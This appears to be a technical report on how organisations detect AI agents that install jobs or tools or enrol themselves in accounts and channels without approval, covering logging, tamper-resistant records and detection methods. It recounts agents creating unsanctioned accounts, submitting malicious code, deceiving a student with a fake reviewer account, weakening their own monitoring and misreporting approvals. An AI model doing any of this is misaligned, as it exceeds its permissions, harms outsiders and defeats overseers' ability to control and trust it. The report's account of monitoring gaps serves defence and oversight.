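|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-installation** | | | | |
| Scheduled job or service | A job that the task names or the operator set up | The computer's list of jobs and services; tool-call log | Register entry with the job, its purpose and an end date | High if it starts an agent, otherwise medium |
| Added package or extension | Software from the company's store, in a workspace that the harness deletes | Package installer's log; software inventory | Written task, or the list of approved software | Medium, or high if it can read passwords or keys |
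| New tool connection | A connection that the agent's owner chose | Changes to the harness's configuration; first call to the new tool | Register entry with the tool and the data it reaches | Medium, or high if the tool can alter data |
| Further copy of the agent | A helper that the harness starts and stops with the task | List of running programs; the model provider's usage record | Register entry for the copy, with its own owner | High |
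| **Self-enrolment** | | | | |
| New account | An account that the identity team creates for a named agent | Directory log; for outside services, sign-up traffic and confirmation emails | Register entry with the service and account name | Medium, or high at an outside service or under a false identity |
| Channel or group membership | An invitation from the channel's or group's owner | The service's membership log | The owner's invitation and a register entry | Low if the agent can only read, medium if it can take requests, high if the group carries permissions |
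| Delegated access | Consent by the account's holder for a named agent, with limits and an end date | Consent log; list of active grants | The holder's own consent and a register entry | High |
| Client or device | Enrolment by the team that manages devices and sign-in | Lists of clients and devices in the sign-in system | That team's request record and a register entry | High |

An incident is high severity if it lets an agent run without anyone starting it, such as by creating a job that restarts the agent, or if it gives the agent permissions it lacked before. An account at an outside service is also high severity because the company can't delete it on its own and can't see most of the activity in it.

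### The UK AI Security Institute case

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing created accounts and email addresses on the open internet without being told to. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents were attempting a cyber range, a simulated network in which they had to reach a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models to compare a new range with an existing one, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

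These figures are not rates for deployed products. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous uses. No agent broke out of its test environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in such a set-up attacked real targets. In some runs, according to SC Media (2026), agents on the harder range were mistakenly given the instructions for the easier one, which may have pushed them towards more drastic measures. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

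The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). A Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that an open-source project on GitHub was connected to its target. It created a GitHub account and proposed a change containing malicious code to the project. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the code and warned the project's maintainer. The agent then altered the code to look harmless, argued with the student in public, and used a second account it had created to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change. According to SC Media, the student told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion until he ran the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

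The accounts remained after the runs that created them had ended. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and other leftovers, which later agents found and used. When GitHub suspended one account, the agent appealed. Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token that another agent had left exposed, then registered accounts with six outside network services for a set-up that never worked. Noqta, a technology site, is a secondary source, but the detail fits AISI's description of agents reusing what others had left behind.

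AISI learned of this through its general security monitoring, not from the accounts. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also suspended internal access to the most capable models. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and continued for up to three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

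AISI describes the main behaviours under four headings: the attack on the open-source project, the deception of real people, the planting of instructions for other AI systems, and collaboration between agents. Account creation comes up under several of these but has no heading of its own, which is reasonable in a report that explains what the agents were trying to do. For an operator that wants an early warning, account creation is a more useful signal, because the agent created the account before proposing the malicious change. This advantage is plausible but unproven, because GitHub held the record of the new account and AISI could have seen only the traffic to the sign-up page and perhaps a confirmation email.

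Under the company's rules, the GitHub accounts, the email addresses and the six registrations that Noqta describes all count as self-enrolment. The agent's internet access doesn't change this, because AISI granted it for downloading tools. The malicious proposal is mainly an unapproved external write, because the agent published it on an outside site. It is also an attempt at self-installation, because the code would have run for the agent on other people's machines.

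AISI writes that the 19 actions were clusters of a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page has a single entry for them. The company would likewise count each connected cluster as one incident, but list every account separately because each must be removed individually. AISI had to work with GitHub to clear up what the agents had left. Anthropic does not count the AISI case among its own four incidents, which arose from a different partner's misconfigured tests.

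Later research gives a reason to keep the agent's beliefs out of the membership tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The agent's reasoning would therefore give a reviewer little help in deciding whether it "knew" that an account was real, but the reviewer could check whether the account exists.

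The investigation found similar results in other models, although their frequency seems to vary greatly. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Because the replays start partway through a run that went wrong, in an unusually tempting situation, the 83 per cent figure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would get that far.

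AISI (2026) has since strengthened its sandboxing and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

### Packages, vague requests and default connections

In the AISI case, there was little doubt that the accounts were unapproved. Some cases in ordinary work are harder to judge, often because the task itself requires an installation or a registration.

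The build-repair agent, for example, has to install the missing library. If it does so in a temporary workspace that the harness deletes, nothing remains, so the answer to the third question about self-installation is no. If it adds the library to the project's dependency list, the library remains but becomes part of the company's product and does nothing for the agent, so the answer to the second question is no. But suppose the agent also installs a log-search tool on a shared build server to speed up its diagnosis. The tool helps the agent and will still be there for its next run, and neither the task nor the register mentions it, so this is self-installation, even though the tool is harmless and a human engineer might have done the same.

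Some packages set up a background service during installation. The company asks the four questions about the service separately, because an employee who approved a library did not necessarily approve a program that runs all day. If the service only supports the product, it fails the second question. If it gives the agent a standing connection to other machines, it is an incident, and the investigator records the package's installer as a cause. Whether the package is malicious is a matter for the company's checks on its software suppliers.

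Vague requests are harder to classify because the reviewer has to interpret them. Suppose an employee tells an agent, "Find out what the new testing service costs and try it on last night's build." The agent can't try the service without an account, so it creates one. On a strict reading, any account not in the register is an incident. Two reviewers would easily agree on that, but the company would record an incident even when an agent had only done what it was asked. On a loose reading, the request covers anything that helps complete it, which could include a paid plan, a second account after the first trial ends, or an account in the name of an invented employee.

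The company takes such a request to authorize only what the agent needs to do the job. Here that is one free account at the named service, in the company's name, for as long as the trial takes. The request doesn't cover the paid plan, the extra account or the false name. The employee must also have the authority to approve an account, because a junior colleague's request can't authorize an account that the colleague couldn't have opened alone. The reviewer relies on the written request, not the employee's later recollection, because people tend to remember approving things that turned out well. If two reviewers still disagree, the class owner decides and adds the case to the card as an example. A harness that pauses to ask the employee before any sign-up would avoid most of these disputes but cause some interruptions.

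An unregistered connection may come from the harness's default settings rather than from an agent's action. Suppose that an update to the harness connects every agent to a new document-search service, and the next morning the company finds 400 connections that the register doesn't list. No agent made a tool call to create them. The supplier chose the default, and the company installed the update without checking it. This is a configuration fault, which the company should fix by approving the connection or switching it off. The company can usually identify a default connection by its timing, because it appears when the harness starts, before the model has produced any output, and tends to appear on many agents at once.

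Responsibility is less clear when an agent and a harness each do part of the work. An agent might write a new server's address into a configuration file, and the harness then connects to the server automatically at the next start. The company treats this as self-installation because the agent chose the server. If the agent calls a tool the operator has approved, and the harness registers itself with that tool's service in the background, the company treats the registration as part of the approved connection.

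### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools by employees without their organisation's approval. If an employee installs an unapproved coding agent on a work laptop, that is shadow AI, not self-installation, because a person installed the agent. The company needs to talk to the employee, find out what the agent could read and perhaps offer an approved alternative. After a self-installation, the company needs to stop the agent and find out whether other agents have done the same.

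An installation by an agent and one by an employee can leave almost identical records, such as a new agent program in the software inventory and a new key for a model provider's service. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to find out what started the installer. If an agent's tool-call log contains the command, the agent did it. If the agent runs under the employee's account and nobody kept its tool calls, the reviewer can't tell from the inventory alone and records the cause as "unknown". This problem may be common. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit in which 68 per cent of organisations could not accurately distinguish AI agents' activity from that of people.

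Figures on unapproved tools usually mix the categories. ITPro also reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, which sells security products for this problem. A third of respondents had found an "unauthorized, shadow, or misconfigured" MCP server in the previous 12 months, and 54 per cent had confirmed or suspected one. Some of these servers might have come from agents, some from employees and the rest from careless defaults, so the survey doesn't show how common self-installation is. It suggests that a company that looks for unapproved tool connections will probably find some, and should decide beforehand which ones count as agent incidents.

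A shadow agent can install things itself. If the employee's unapproved coding agent creates a nightly job that the employee didn't ask for, the job is self-installation, and the company opens an incident in addition to the shadow AI case. The agent's other actions aren't in the register, but the company doesn't open an incident for each one, because the agent's missing approval already explains why they aren't there. If the employee did ask for the job, a person gave the instruction, so the company handles the job as part of the shadow AI case.

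Employees often follow an agent's installation instructions, and they usually know what they are installing. The company counts the result as self-installation only if the agent supplied the command or link and concealed or misdescribed what it would do. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test tried something similar with strangers, sending them messages and files to persuade them, or their own coding tools, to run its code. Under a rule based only on who ran the code, the victims would have been held responsible.

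### Classifying the build-repair agent's two actions

The nightly job meets all four conditions for self-installation. The agent's tool-call log contains the command that created the job, the job starts the agent, and it will do so every night until somebody deletes it. The register has no entry for the job, and the written task was only to repair the build. The incident's subtype is a scheduled job or service, and its default severity is high because the job starts an agent without anyone's involvement.

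Joining the development team's chat counts as self-enrolment, in the channel membership category. The chat service lists the agent as a member, the agent can use the membership, and neither the task nor the register covers it. The default severity is medium because the agent can also receive requests there. The membership therefore matters enough to record, which was in doubt earlier, but it is still unclear whether it is "significant" under the US agencies' definition. The company could reasonably keep it in its own records without describing it to outsiders as a control incident.

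Because one agent installed the job and joined the chat during the same task, the company opens a single record under self-installation, with a tag for self-enrolment. The record lists the job and the membership on separate lines, each with its own removal date, because deleting the job doesn't remove the agent from the chat. If the development team decides it likes having the agent there, the person responsible can add the membership to the register from that day on. The incident stays on record because nobody had approved the membership when the agent joined.

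## The records needed to see what an agent did

The invented company classified the build-repair agent's two actions with three records: the harness's tool-call log, the chat service's list of members and the approval register. The log and the member list are telemetry, the records that systems produce about what happened in them. Operators have to arrange telemetry in advance, because they usually can't rerun an agent to find out what it did. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that an AI model may behave differently when it receives the same input twice. Their report, which NIST published as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It mainly collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is. The known difficulties it lists in monitoring deployed AI include logging across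 distributed infrastructure, identifying deceptive behaviour and a lack of shared information about incidents. The build-repair case involves the first two, because traces of the agent's calls are spread over several systems and the agent's own account of its work may omit those calls.

### Six sources of telemetry

The model transcript contains all the model's inputs and outputs: the instructions, the task, tool results, the model's requests for further tool calls and its final answer. It may also include the model's written reasoning, although some providers release only a summary. Other sources give little indication of why an agent did something. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for more telemetry of this kind because conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's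 behaviour. The transcript can't establish what happened outside the model, since the harness may have refused a call that the model requested. The written reasoning may also omit what influenced the model's choice.

The harness log lists each tool call with its inputs, account, time and result. It should also include calls the harness refused, because these are often near-misses. The log's main weakness is that it records a script's text and printed output, but not necessarily what each command did. A program the script starts may also keep running after the call returns.

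The host is the computer on which the commands run. Its log can show which programs started, which files changed and which scheduled jobs were added, so it fills in much of what the harness log leaves out about scripts. But it contains no information about the task, and if several agents share an account on one machine, it may not show which of them acted. If the harness deletes the agent's workspace after each task, any logs stored there are lost unless the company has already copied them elsewhere.

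Network logs record which machines connected to which addresses, when, and how much data they exchanged. Encryption normally hides the content, so joining a chat channel and reading one look much the same. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, which can record more if the operator sets it up to decrypt the traffic. A destination can be revealing even without the content. Outgoing traffic through Tor alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its agents' activity in July.

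An identity provider checks passwords and keys and issues the tokens that accounts use to reach other services. Its log covers sign-ins, new accounts, changes to groups and consents to delegated access, so it is a main source of evidence for self-enrolment. The log usually doesn't record what an account did at a service after signing in. If an agent uses an employee's account, the log shows only the employee's identity.

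The receiving service is the system the agent acted on, such as a chat service, a code repository or a database. Its log records the effect of the call, for example a new member or an altered file, and is usually the best evidence that the action took place. It doesn't record the agent's task or the approval. These logs vary in quality, and an outside service may not share its own. Still, these logs can be enough to uncover a case. The researchers who found the German wiki worked from what the agents had posted there, without OpenAI's logs.

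For the build-repair agent's two actions, the six sources would contain roughly the following.

| Source | Nightly job | Chat membership | Who holds it if a vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model transcript | The request to create the job, perhaps with a reason | The request to join, perhaps with a reason | Vendor |
| Harness log | The command, account, time and result | The call, account, time and result | Vendor |
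| Host log | A new scheduled job and the program that created it | A program that opened a connection | Whoever runs the computer, often the vendor |
| Network log | Possibly nothing, if the agent worked on the build server itself | A connection to the chat service | Vendor for traffic leaving its machines; the company for traffic on its own network |
| Identity provider's log | Probably nothing, because the account had already signed in | A sign-in to the chat service | The company, if the agent uses an account in its directory |
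| Receiving service's log | The build server's record of the job | A new member, with the time of joining | The company, or the outside firm that runs the service |

A company that buys an agent as a hosted service therefore has mostly the records in the lower half of the table. The TechRadar piece recommends that it use these logs to establish what each agent normally does. This works for actions that change something in the company's systems, but less well for what the agent read, searched for or tried without success, since many services don't log these in detail.

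The company can ask for the rest in its contract, such as a daily export of tool calls, a minimum retention period and a deadline for handing over transcripts after an incident. Participants in the May workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. The October guidance includes sharing timelines and transcripts with affected parties, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but unlike a contract, it is voluntary.

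### Identity in the US guidance

The TechRadar piece criticises the October guidance because its monitoring practice, number 3.2, names the model, harness, host and network layers but not the identity layer. The identity layer includes OAuth grants, API tokens (keys that programs present to a service) and service principals (accounts that belong to programs). The piece argues that deployed agents act through this layer, and that it supplies evidence the agents don't write themselves. The lawyers' summary in the National Law Review lists the same four layers for monitoring as the guidance.

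The guidance does address identity elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA include credential management in their general preparation, and their response practices include revoking any credentials that an agent has accessed. The document also refers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The criticism therefore holds for the list of things to monitor, but not for the guidance as a whole.

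The guidance's main audience helps explain the omission. An agent in a sealed test environment may have no real accounts, while one that answers a company's customers may use several every minute. But identity records matter in training too. For example, when one of OpenAI's models used the exposed access key, the service that issued it would have been well placed to detect this.

Identity logs are only as informative as the accounts behind them, so adding them would not solve the problem alone. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, which can make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. The principles, which NIST published on 27 October, would give every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards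 and technology don't fully meet all ten.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, the joint guidance that six agencies from five countries issued in May, covers identity in more detail than logging. CISA's (2026) announcement of the guidance lists accountability gaps among the risks of agents and recommends strong identity management and continuous monitoring, but it doesn't specify which fields a deployer should log. The guidance also favours short-lived credentials over lasting ones. Short-lived credentials would help with records as well as security, because a credential issued for one session ties every sign-in that uses it to that session.

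### A minimum event record

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends recording prompts, model activity, tool executions and changes to the agent's memory, according to the consultancy RockCyber. For agents that do biological research, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* adds the original objective, each revision of the plan, requests for further access, and human approvals, refusals and overrides. It argues that reviewers should look at the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be harmful even if each step is harmless.

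These lists suit investigators, who want as much information as possible. For routine use, the invented company needs a record small enough to keep for each of its 2,000,000 daily calls, so it chooses the fields that its membership tests require. Here is the record for the call that joined the development team's chat.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Agent and version | Build-repair agent 17; versions of the model, harness and standing instructions |
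| Session | 48213 |
| On behalf of | The developer who opened the repair ticket |
| Account used | The agent's own company account |
| Task scope | "Repair the failed nightly build", with the ticket number |
| Tool and arguments | Chat tool, "join"; channel: development team |
| Approval reference | None found in the register |
| Result | Succeeded; the chat service returned a membership number |

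A reviewer can use this record to answer all three questions for self-enrolment. The reviewer could have answered only the first, whether a service listed a new member, from an ordinary success message in the chat service's log.

The harness has to fill in the fields, and the model must not be able to edit them. The harness copies the task scope from the ticket before the model produces any output, so nothing the agent writes later can widen the task. It also looks up the approval reference in the register, because an agent that could supply its own reference could cite an approval that didn't exist or that covered something else. If the harness finds no approval, it must record "none found" rather than leave the field blank. A blank could mean that the harness never checked, and a reviewer who read every blank as a missing approval would open many false cases after a fault in the register.

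The version field matters because a supplier can change a model without changing the agent's name. If 30 agents start joining chat channels in the same week, the company will want to know whether they all received an update the day before. The May workshop also highlighted the need for detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and outside dependencies.

The harness records the time, tool and arguments of each call before carrying it out, and adds the result afterwards. If the call crashes the harness or shuts down the machine, the entry remains without a result, and somebody can investigate.

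For calls that carry a long script, the company stores the first part of the text and a hash of the whole. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different string. The full script stays in the transcript, and an investigator can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it.

### Joining records across systems and agents

The minimum record covers one call as the harness logged it. To confirm that the agent is still in the chat, or to find out what else it did there, the reviewer has to match this record with others. This is simplest if every system stores the same identifier.

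When a session starts, the harness creates a long random number called a trace ID and attaches it to every call in that session. Each event also gets its own ID and stores the ID of its parent, the event that caused it. Suppose an employee's ticket starts a planning agent (event A). The planning agent hands the repair to the build-repair agent (B), which asks a testing agent to run some checks (C), and the testing agent joins a chat channel (D). All four events have the same trace ID, and each event's parent is the one before it, so a reviewer who starts with an unexplained chat member can get back to the employee in three steps.

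In the "on behalf of" field, the company stores both the employee at the start of this chain and the immediate caller. If each agent entered only whoever gave it the work, the record for D would name the build-repair agent, which has no authority to approve anything.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project, provides a common format for such traces. Its conventions for generative AI set standard field names so that tools from different suppliers can read one another's records. They cover model calls, agent runs and tool executions, with fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the tool and the individual tool call. Recording message text and tool-call arguments is optional because both may contain sensitive data. At the end of 2025 the project still classed these conventions as "in development", so names could change between versions. The conventions also had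 no standard field for a task's scope or for an approval, so operators that adopt them have to add their own.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST listed the lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools as one of the barriers to monitoring AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. MeriTalk reports that NIST is now considering how its log-management guide, SP 800-92, should cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence, and that it may develop common practices for tracing what AI systems do.

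Many services don't store a trace ID that somebody else created, and the chat service may be one of them. The reviewer then has to match records by account and time, which works much better if each agent has its own account. The company's agents make about 23 calls a second. If the clocks of the harness and the chat service could differ by up to two seconds either way, the reviewer must consider a four-second window. That window contains about 93 calls on average if all 400 agents share one account, but about 0.23 if each agent has its own, so the right call will often be the only candidate. Agents work in bursts, so the window will contain more calls at busy times, but the difference remains large. The membership number in the result field would settle the match if the chat service logs it too.

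In systems of several agents, the trace ID passes from one agent to another only when the harness carries the message. If an agent leaves a note in a shared folder, a code repository or a public wiki and another agent acts on it, the second agent's trace begins with its own task and has no link to the note's author, which better matching doesn't fix. The agents in the German wiki and in OpenAI's internal repository communicated this way, so tracing fails on the unapproved channels that the company most wants to detect.

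The company can restore part of the link by recording what each agent reads, with a hash of the content and its source. If one agent wrote a file and another later read a file with the same hash, an investigator can connect them. If the file was edited in between, even slightly, the hashes won't match, and the investigator has to search for similar text instead. Reads from an agent's long-term memory need to be recorded the same way, because a note that an agent saves today may affect a session next month under a different trace ID. NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels. This also makes records more complete, because the harness can attach an identifier to every message in a channel that it runs.

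Poor tracing can lead an operator to stop agents that did nothing wrong. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its framework for responding to AI incidents that if an operator can't tell how far an incident reached, it may shut down far more than it needs to. The invented company, for example, might stop all 400 agents because it couldn't show which three had read a particular note.

### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

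A log is poor evidence if the agent could have edited it. Agents have weakened their own monitoring, and an agent that can run commands on a computer can often delete files there, including logs, perhaps only to free up disk space. According to the National Law Review, the October practices therefore include keeping monitoring processes and logs where agents can't access or interfere with them, and making logs tamper-resistant.

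The invented company's harness sends each record straight to a separate log server. The account it uses there can add records but can't change or delete them, and no agent has access to this account. Different people administer the log server and the agents' machines, so a single stolen password doesn't give access to both.

The server also chains the records together with hashes. If rₙ is the record with number n and H is the function that calculates a hash, the server stores

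hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

with each record. Every hash thus depends on all the records before it. If someone alters record 500, the stored hash for record 500 no longer fits, and recalculating it would change hash 501 and all the later ones. An intruder who controlled the whole server could recalculate the entire chain, or cut off its end. To expose this, the company copies the latest hash to an unconnected system every hour, and anything that changes records older than the last copy will then produce a mismatch.

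The chain reveals changes to stored records, but it can't reveal that a record never arrived. To detect missing records, the harness numbers its calls within each session, so a jump from 112 to 115 means that two are missing. The company also compares totals with the model provider's usage record once a day. The operator should have a policy in place for shutting agents down if the monitoring stops or somebody tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and should check that logging works before restarting them.

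Even a perfectly preserved transcript can contain false statements. A tool call in the transcript is good evidence that the model requested the call, but the sentence "I have left the chat channel" is only the agent's claim, which can be checked against the chat service's member list. The final summary can also leave things out. The build-repair agent's summary might truthfully report a working build without mentioning the chat or the nightly job. OpenAI found that one of its models, during training, had told later runs of itself to hide mistakes from the user.

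The TechRadar piece advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. This is sensible, but receiving systems have limits too. If an agent signs up to a service under an invented name, the service's log records that name. The company therefore looks for records from two independent systems before it closes a serious case, such as the harness's record of the command and the build server's list of jobs.

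Investigators may use another AI model to read long transcripts, since few people have time to read hundreds of tool calls. The October practices include having humans verify key facts, cross-checking with models from outside the family of the model that caused the incident, and treating an agent's output as possibly containing an attack on the monitor. For example, if a transcript contains an instruction to ignore the next ten calls, the reviewing model must treat it as evidence and not follow it.

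### Storage, retention and privacy

The minimum record takes up about 2 KB on average, an assumption that leaves room for fairly long arguments. The storage for all the company's agents is then

2,000,000 calls × 2 KB = 4 GB a day
4 GB × 180 days = 720 GB

before compression or backups. That would fit on one ordinary disk. Software that keeps the records searchable will need more space and may cost much more than the disk, but storage alone is no reason to skip the minimum record.

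Transcripts are larger, and their size depends greatly on how the company stores them. Suppose each call adds 10 KB of new text to the model's input, and a session has 200 calls. If the company stores only the new text, the session takes 2 MB. But the harness normally resends all the earlier text with each call, so a log that saves every input in full would contain 10 KB for the first call, 20 KB for the second and so on, totaling 201 MB. The company's 10,000 daily sessions would need about 20 GB a day by the first method and 2 TB by the second.

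The company chose 180 days because incidents are often discovered late. According to the TechRadar piece, 72 days passed before anyone detected the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which would have left 18 days to find evidence in the first case, six in the second and none in the third. Even 180 days isn't always enough, since OpenAI took about seven months to discover one of its models' file uploads.

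Keeping everything for longer increases the risk to privacy. A transcript contains whatever the agent read and whatever employees typed, which can include customers' letters, salary figures, passwords and an employee's account of an illness. A manager could use the transcripts to judge staff, and an intruder could read years of the company's business in one place. *SI-4 System Monitoring*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls ("SI" stands for system and information integrity), warns that matching records between systems can also create links with unintended consequences for privacy.

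Homeland Security News Wire accepts such objections but argues for proportionate monitoring, with limited retention and controls on who can see the data. The invented company follows this approach by keeping different records for different periods. Its estimates assume that 1 per cent of calls, spread over 5 per cent of sessions, touch one of the six boundaries behind its incident classes.

| Record | Kept for | Approximate size | Who may read it |
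|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum records of all calls | 180 days | 720 GB | Security team |
| Minimum records of calls that touch a boundary | Two years | 29 GB | Security team and class owners |
| All transcripts | 30 days | 600 GB | Two named investigators, with an open case |
| Transcripts of sessions that touch a boundary | 180 days | 180 GB | The same two investigators |
| Approval register, with all past versions | Two years | Very small | Anyone who runs or reviews agents |

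The harness removes any passwords and keys it detects before it stores anything. The log server records each time an investigator opens a transcript, and someone outside the security team reviews that list every month.

This arrangement loses some evidence. If an agent does something in March that the company has no incident class for, and somebody reports it in June, the minimum record will still show the call, but the transcript will be gone. The company would know what the agent did but not what it had read beforehand, so it might never learn whether planted text was the cause. An operator whose agents handle dangerous materials or large payments could reasonably keep all its transcripts for longer.

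When an incident occurs, the company suspends deletion for every session that might be connected with it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise deciding in advance how these holds fit with retention schedules and privacy duties. Otherwise an automatic job may delete the transcripts while people are still discussing whether they are allowed to keep them.

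## Detecting unapproved actions

The invented company now records every tool call, including the one that scheduled the nightly job and the one that joined the development team's chat. It still has to find those two among 2,000,000 calls a day. It can match events against the approval register, write fixed rules for risky events, look for departures from an agent's usual behaviour, plant canaries, or have a second model read the transcripts. Each method works well for some incident classes and misses almost all incidents in others.

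### Matching events against the approval register

Self-installation and self-enrolment usually add an entry to a list somewhere, such as a computer's scheduled jobs or a chat channel's members. The company can therefore compare new entries with the register. It runs this procedure every hour:

1. Collect every new account, membership, access grant, client, device, scheduled job, service, package and tool connection. Take them from the systems that hold them, such as the directory, the consent log and each computer's list of jobs.
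2. Attach an agent to each item. Look up the account that created the item, then search the harness log for a matching tool call at that time. Set aside items that no agent created.
3. Look for a valid approval. The register must list this item for this agent, the entry must be older than the item and still in force, and the approver must have had the authority to give it.
4. Flag every item without a valid approval, and attach its probable class, the tool call and the task.

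The nightly job appears in step 1 as a new entry on the build server. In step 2, the harness log links it to build-repair agent 17 and session 48213. The register has no entry for the job, so the procedure flags it within about an hour as probable self-installation, if the logs arrive on time. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) warns that a fully connected log source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

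The company collects new items both from logs of changes and by comparing today's list with yesterday's, because a log may lose an entry and a comparison misses anything an agent created and deleted in between. Its agents produce about 4,000 installation and enrolment events a day, which a computer can look up in seconds. The larger burden is the time people spend keeping the register up to date.

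Step 3 never relies on what the agent says. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites real-world cases in which coding agents merged changes into a project without authorisation and falsely claimed somebody had approved them.

The written task is harder to check automatically. Under the company's class tests, a task can authorise an installation that the register doesn't list, but a program can't reliably tell whether "repair the failed nightly build" covers a particular installation. The procedure skips temporary workspaces and software on the approved list. It flags the remaining installations, and a reviewer reads the ticket for each one. Some of the flagged installations will turn out to be legitimate work.

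The method finds only items on lists that the company can read. It misses an account at an outside service unless some trace reaches the company. It also misses file uploads and misleading summaries, because these actions don't create a list item to match.

### Stale registers and borrowed credentials

If a manager approves a job by email and nobody records the approval, the procedure flags legitimate work. If this happens with 1 per cent of the 4,000 daily events, the company gets 40 extra false alerts a day, and reviewers may start to assume that every flag is a clerical error.

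An outdated approval that nobody removed is worse, because it produces no alert. Suppose the development team invited the build-repair agent to its chat for a two-week trial in the spring, and the register still lists the invitation in October. The procedure would find a valid approval and accept the agent's membership in the chat. To prevent this, the company gives every entry an end date. Each month it also asks the approvers of 50 randomly chosen entries whether those approvals still apply.

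Missing ownership records cause similar problems in ordinary security work. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* describes a test in which CISA staff simulated attacks on two organisations. At one, analysts closed a real alert as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server. The TechRadar piece recommends an inventory listing each deployed agent's owner, access and model, which would help with this problem.

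Step 2 fails when an agent works under a person's credentials. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent use her account, and the agent gives a calendar service access to her mailbox. The consent log lists only the developer. If the company has a record of the agent's tool calls, it can still find the call that gave consent. Otherwise, the grant looks like the developer's own decision and is excluded under the procedure. Checking every employee's grants against the agent register would flag a lot of legitimate activity, since employees don't need entries in it.

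Separate accounts for agents mostly solve this. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger governance of such non-human identities. An agent can still create a new account and continue under it, as the Mythos 5 agent did on GitHub, so the procedure also has to look up who created each account and attribute the new account's actions to the agent that created it.

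### Fixed rules on risky events

A fixed rule describes an event that deserves an alert almost whenever it happens. The company writes one rule to detect when any agent account creates a job to start the harness, and another to detect when any agent account changes a logging setting. Software compares each incoming event with each rule, and if the event meets all of a rule's conditions, it sends an alert with the rule's name and the event.

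Good candidates for detection are events that routine work rarely requires or that are hard to reverse. According to the National Law Review's summary, US agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example of a control incident.

Fixed rules need no approval register, so an organisation can start with them while it is still building one. They use very little computing time, but they miss actions their author didn't foresee, and somebody has to revise them whenever the agents get new tools. Rules that search the text of a command are especially weak, because many commands can create the same scheduled job. A rule that checks the host's list of scheduled jobs for new entries works whichever command the agent used.

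### Deviation from usual behaviour

An agent that suddenly behaves differently may be doing something nobody approved. To detect this, the company picks a few measurable features, such as the tools an agent uses and the number of addresses it connects to, and records them for four weeks. Software works out a normal range for each feature and sends an alert when a session falls far outside it. For a count x with a past mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the count usually varies, a common score is

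z = (x − μ) / σ

If an agent connects to an average of 12 addresses per session, with a standard deviation of 3, a session with 30 addresses scores (30 − 12) / 3 = 6. The company might set its alert threshold at 4, so this session would trigger an alert. Averages are less useful for rare events, so the software also sends an alert when an agent does something for the first time. It would have sent one when the build-repair agent joined a chat channel, which that agent had never done.

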